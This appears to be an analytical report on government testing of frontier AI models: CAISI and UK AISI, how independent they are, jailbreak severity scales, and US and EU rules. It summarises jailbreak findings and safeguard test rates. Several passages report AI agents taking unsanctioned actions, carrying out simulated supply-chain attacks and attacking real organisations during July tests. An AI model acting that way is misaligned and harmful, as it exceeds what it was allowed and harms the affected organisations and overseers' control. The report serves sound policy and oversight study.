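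CAISI may also have mostly measured what the two models could do, in which case its results would appear as scores, not vulnerabilities. Credit also depends on the developers, who write the system cards. When Anthropic described its work with the two institutes in 2025, it didn't say which had found what. But OpenAI gave CAISI full credit for the ChatGPT Agent flaws that year, so it doesn't seem reluctant to name the centre.

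The most likely explanation for the missing credits is that CAISI had less time than UK AISI to attack the safeguards on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. It has fewer than a third of UK AISI's staff, and it spent part of June and July assessing Chinese models. The missing credits are poor evidence that its testers are less skilled, but they suggest that Americans currently rely on a British institute for much of what they know about weaknesses in American products. That makes the September request look more damaging.

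### Dependence on developers' goodwill

Regulators can fall under the influence of the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture. CAISI and UK AISI are more exposed to this than most regulators because they can't require developers to give them access. A developer that disliked a report could send the testers its next model late, or tell them less about how its safeguards work, without breaking any rule. It could also turn to private evaluators, and it could limit what they see or stop using them. AP reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both been promoting such firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role this would leave for government testing.

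Testers could soften their findings without writing anything false, by leaving out a model's name or letting the developer publish first. UK AISI has done both. Its Trends Report leaves systems unnamed, and it let OpenAI give the first account of the 2025 repairs. Each choice may have an innocent reason, since developers share more with testers who keep information confidential, and a delay can protect users while a repair is under way.

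UK AISI has also published many results that are unflattering to the developers, including those on GPT-5.5. In August 2026, it named Mythos 5 as the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions in its July tests. In the autumn, it published high rates of simulated supply-chain attacks for both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI less than a month after the institute's August report. Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation, and under a voluntary agreement it didn't have to. No evidence shows that Anthropic was punishing the institute for the report, and there is good reason to doubt it. Other organisations outside the United States also went without the model, and UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5.1 by October for a study that was very critical of Mythos 5.

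These publications show that UK AISI is willing to criticise the companies it depends on, but outsiders can't tell how often it holds back because they don't see what it leaves out. CAISI's recent record is too limited to judge in the same way. The pressure on CAISI to keep quiet, however, has come from the White House, while OpenAI has argued for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may value competent testers, or it may prefer a small voluntary body to security agencies that could delay its releases, or both.

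Bringing in other assessors could reduce the dependence. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check how security agencies apply the June order's standards. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. They would still need the developers' permission to examine a model, unless Congress made access compulsory. Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and double its regular funding, but would leave the agreements voluntary.

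## Whether industry expectations have changed

OpenAI's September 2025 post about its work with CAISI and UK AISI says the collaborations were "raising the bar for the wider industry". The post covers only OpenAI's systems and gives no evidence about any other developer. Further down, the company says more modestly that it hopes the work will serve as a model for the field. The first claim was closer to a prediction than a finding, since CAISI had announced testing agreements with only two developers by then.

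By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check whether industry expectations had changed. If they have risen, more developers should be letting governments test their models and giving the testers deeper access. Developers should also be publishing what the testers found and what they fixed, and waiting for an outside retest before release. Eventually official rules should require some of these practices, because companies can drop voluntary ones when they become inconvenient. The evidence is good for the growth in testing but much weaker for the other changes.

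### More developers accept testing

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. That raised the number of participating developers from two to five. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American frontier lab now took part, which is true only if Meta doesn't count as one. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports, though, that Meta attended a White House meeting in August about the government's new plan for testing models, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

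CAISI also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that had not yet been released. Counting from the first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month, which is a lot for such a small centre. But NIST didn't break the total down by developer or say how many evaluations tested safeguards, so the total doesn't show how many weaknesses were found.

The new participants have said little about the arrangement. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical and national security expertise complemented the company's own testing, and Google declined to comment further, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. In July, Google said it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the US government before release, Forlini reported.

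### Access is deeper, at least for US testers

In addition to the access promised in 2024, the 2026 agreements support testing in classified settings and allow evaluators from other parts of the government to take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. NIST described the agreements together, so it isn't clear whether xAI, for example, gives testers as much access as OpenAI does.

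Anthropic has made the most specific promises. When the government lifted the export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic offered US officials early access. It has also promised to share the new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak so that others can test them independently. Most of the repairs in 2025 and 2026 had no such test.

The early access Anthropic offered is limited to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic presumably decides which models qualify. Its promises are to the US government, and two months after making them, the company released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first.

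### Most of the published repairs come from two companies

The detailed public accounts of weaknesses that government testers found, and of how developers responded, come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In May, NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without naming a weakness in any of their models. The agreements were too new for anyone to fairly expect a record of repairs, but a change in industry expectations would have to show up at these companies too, not only at the two that volunteered first.

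CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models can't fill this gap, because CAISI can test those models without their developers agreeing to the testing or to fix anything.

Private organisations have compared the strength of different companies' safeguards more directly. A July test by FAR.AI found Google's and xAI's models far easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. FAR.AI published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" with the results, which consists entirely of defences that other developers already run in their products, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). So Google and xAI had fallen well short of a higher standard even though the techniques for meeting it already worked at commercial scale.

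The gap between Google and OpenAI may have narrowed since FAR.AI's tests in July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's new Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Attempts still succeeded about four times as often against Google's model, a much smaller difference than FAR.AI found. But the two tests differ so much that Google's safeguards may not have improved at all.

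More developers have published safety policies than have published fixes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index criticizes the frameworks for having "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

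The close contact that government testers have with developers is still not normal for other people who find flaws. In August, researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has a stake in the subject and direct experience of it.

Government safety testing goes further for cars than for AI models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that US regulators crash cars, share the data with the public and then set national standards. CAISI does the equivalent of the crash tests but has no power to set binding standards. In June 2026, officials told it to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

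### Release does not wait for an outside retest

Developers have not adopted the rule that would matter most, holding a release until someone outside the company has checked the repair. OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had finished patching a jailbreak, and it released GPT-5.5 without UK AISI completing its attempt to verify the repair. Anthropic re-released Fable 5 only after CAISI had tested the new safeguards, but by then Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell the model.

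OpenAI has become more willing to delay its models for its own safety checks. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before outsiders can use it. The company said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

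This is a real change from April, if OpenAI is following the process it describes. But the reviewers it names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Although a government finding could influence them, OpenAI doesn't make the release conditional on a government retest.

A retest rule could require the developer to give the original testers a working copy of the repaired system for, say, five days before release, and to publish whether they broke it again. The rule wouldn't have to require that the system withstand the retest, which might be impossible. The developer would still decide whether to release the system, but customers would know if it did so after the testers had broken it again.

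### A shared scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was did produce one attempt at a common standard. On 30 June Anthropic said it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. It published a fuller version a few days later, for cyber jailbreaks only. In this draft Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

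- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. The score is lower if many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
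- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential gets 0.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The final level can be higher than this, but not lower, for example if the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak combines dangerously with another known flaw. If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the finding is informational.

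The same jailbreak can become less serious over time because capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been useful to an attacker. That jailbreak would be no use today because scanners and existing models can already find the flaw, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

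The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November. It gives four scores of 0 to 3 and resembles CVSS, the system for rating ordinary software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and doesn't want anyone to rely on the scale yet. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Business Standard). The Forum's scale probably grew out of Anthropic's draft, given how much the criteria and the companies involved overlap.

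An invented case shows how the scoring works. Suppose a researcher spends three months finding a technique that makes a model write working attacks on many published flaws in web servers, and tells only the developer. Existing tools can already produce some of these attacks. Anyone who has the technique can make it work on the first try. With Anthropic's criteria and the Forum's range of 0 to 3, a reasonable scoring might be:

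| Criterion | While confidential | If the technique leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 1 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 6 | 9 |

Another rater might give the capability gain a 2. The leak raises the total by half, even though the model hasn't changed. If a rival then released a model that wrote the same attacks for anyone who asked, the capability gain would fall to 0 and the jailbreak would become informational under Anthropic's rule.

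This scale is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it has two drawbacks for government testing. CAISI and UK AISI keep their attacks confidential, so everything they report scores 0 for discoverability. A jailbreak from UK AISI would therefore rank below an equally powerful one from a public forum, even if both revealed the same weakness in the safeguards. The scale also counts other companies' models as available tools, so one developer's poor safeguards make jailbreaks of everyone else's models rate as less serious, which does not help raise standards at the weakest company.

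*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed a different scale four days before Anthropic announced its own. It includes "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak survives a long conversation or a long task by an agent, which Anthropic's criteria don't measure separately. The bigger difference is that CNAS wants government agencies to do the rating, while under Anthropic's draft the developer uses the scale to set its own response. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce the attack and its variants, and try them on models from across the industry. This would give better evidence that a jailbreak had been fixed, but CAISI would need many more people.

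### What the rules require

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that tells security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. If a model passes a secret threshold, the order asks the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Forlini reported that the order says this is not a licence or a mandatory clearance. The director of the NSA sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticised this arrangement because no outsider can catch mistakes.

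The order also asks mainly about capability, so a developer could cooperate fully without anyone attacking the safeguards that will protect the public version.

Officials finished the detailed testing framework by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this to reporters and invited companies to take part voluntarily (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). But the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026) and hadn't published them by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

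A developer that knew the thresholds could tune a model to score just below them, which may be a good reason to keep them secret but doesn't explain why the general procedure is secret too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for publication, and that developers of open-source models had been largely left out of the preview. A small developer can't build its product to meet a standard it hasn't read, and a customer can't ask whether a supplier meets it.

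Constantin (2026) argued in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that classified thresholds and a 30-day preview together amount to a gate in practice. This seems plausible after Fable 5, because a company that declines the preview knows that the Commerce Department has already taken one model off the market.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary, and its outside checks come from auditors the companies hire themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal controls in place, and each company "will aim to" have an independent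 board committee review its compliance. The reported milestones don't include a duty to fix what the auditor finds or to let the auditor test the repair.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside testing. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to the company's own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. Signing is optional, but following the code is a recognised way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

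Under the code, a developer should release a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. A serious unrepaired jailbreak would make that judgement hard to defend. But the developer makes the judgement, and the code does not separately require the evaluators to test a fix.

American states have been more cautious about audits. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by disclosing that no outside evaluators were involved.

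| Rule | Binding | Outside testing | Fix | Outside retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No | Requests up to 30 days' government access | No reported duty | No reported duty |
| August testing framework | No | Cyber tests for companies that take part | Not public | Not public |
| September accord | No | An auditor hired by the company | No reported duty | No reported duty |
| EU code of practice | Optional route to complying with a binding law | Yes, with exceptions | Only as far as needed for the developer to judge the risk acceptable | No separate duty |
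| California's SB 53 | Yes | Disclosure only | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | No |

### Voluntary testing or pressure

Even the changes that did happen may have had causes other than the testing OpenAI was praising. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills frightened governments, banks and utilities. In June, the government used export controls against Fable 5. In July, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations during tests. Comparing the dates of these events with the dates of the changes can help rule out some explanations.

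| Change | Date | Pressures that came before it |
|---|---|---|
| First two CAISI agreements | August 2024 | None of the three |
| OpenAI and Anthropic publish repairs | September 2025 | None of the three |
| Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Mythos |
| Executive order | 2 June 2026 | Mythos |
| Anthropic's promises and draft severity scale | 30 June 2026 | Mythos, export controls |
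| White House accord | September 2026 | All three |
| OpenAI describes its staged safety reviews | November 2026 | All three |

The first two rows support the case for voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing, gave the institutes unusual access and fixed the vulnerabilities they found before any government had threatened to take a model off the market. Later arrangements used the same method. NIST said the May agreements built on the earlier ones, and Semafor's report suggests that the August framework did too. Anthropic said its June promises built on nearly two years of work with the US government. CAISI could test Fable 5's new classifier within weeks partly because its staff already knew how to attack Anthropic's safeguards.

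Before Mythos appeared, the administration was already planning to expand testing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the lead in evaluating models for national security risks, so the May agreements might have been made even without Mythos.

After the first agreements, CAISI went nearly two years without announcing one with another developer. It then announced agreements with three at once, within about a month of Mythos. Tom's Hardware reported that the announcement came a day after news that the White House was considering a mandatory review, prompted by Mythos. A company that expects mandatory testing has a good reason to agree to voluntary testing while it can still negotiate the terms. The timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence, although negotiations may have started earlier.

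The export controls seem to have had their clearest effect on one company, Anthropic. On the day it got its best model back, Anthropic offered to share repaired safeguards for independent testing. It also said the episode had shown the need for a common severity scale. CNAS reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access, which also supports coercion as an explanation. But the controls can't explain the May agreements or the executive order, because both came earlier.

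The July incidents also came too late to explain the order, but they probably influenced what followed. OpenAI says it strengthened its requirements for training, testing and deployment after the attack on Hugging Face. One of the accord's milestones is a process for making sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which seems to refer to the July incidents.

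The explanations overlap, because government testing was part of the reason Mythos caused such alarm. UK AISI had found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a whole company network, and an official finding is harder to dismiss than a developer's claim about its own product. Testers can therefore affect the industry by showing governments what the models can do, as well as by finding flaws for developers to fix.

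Voluntary testing probably supplied the method, but most of the new participants and promises probably came from pressure. OpenAI's claim was too strong in September 2025 and is only partly true now. In late 2026, a large American developer would look unusual if it refused all government testing, but it is common practice to release a model before anyone outside the company has checked a fix.

The pressure has also centered on hacking. Mythos, Fable 5 and the July incidents all involved it, and the testing under the June order and the August framework is for hacking too. There has been no comparable crisis over the biological safeguards that UK AISI spent the summer of 2025 attacking. In the United States, outside testing of those safeguards still depends mostly on agreements that either side can abandon.
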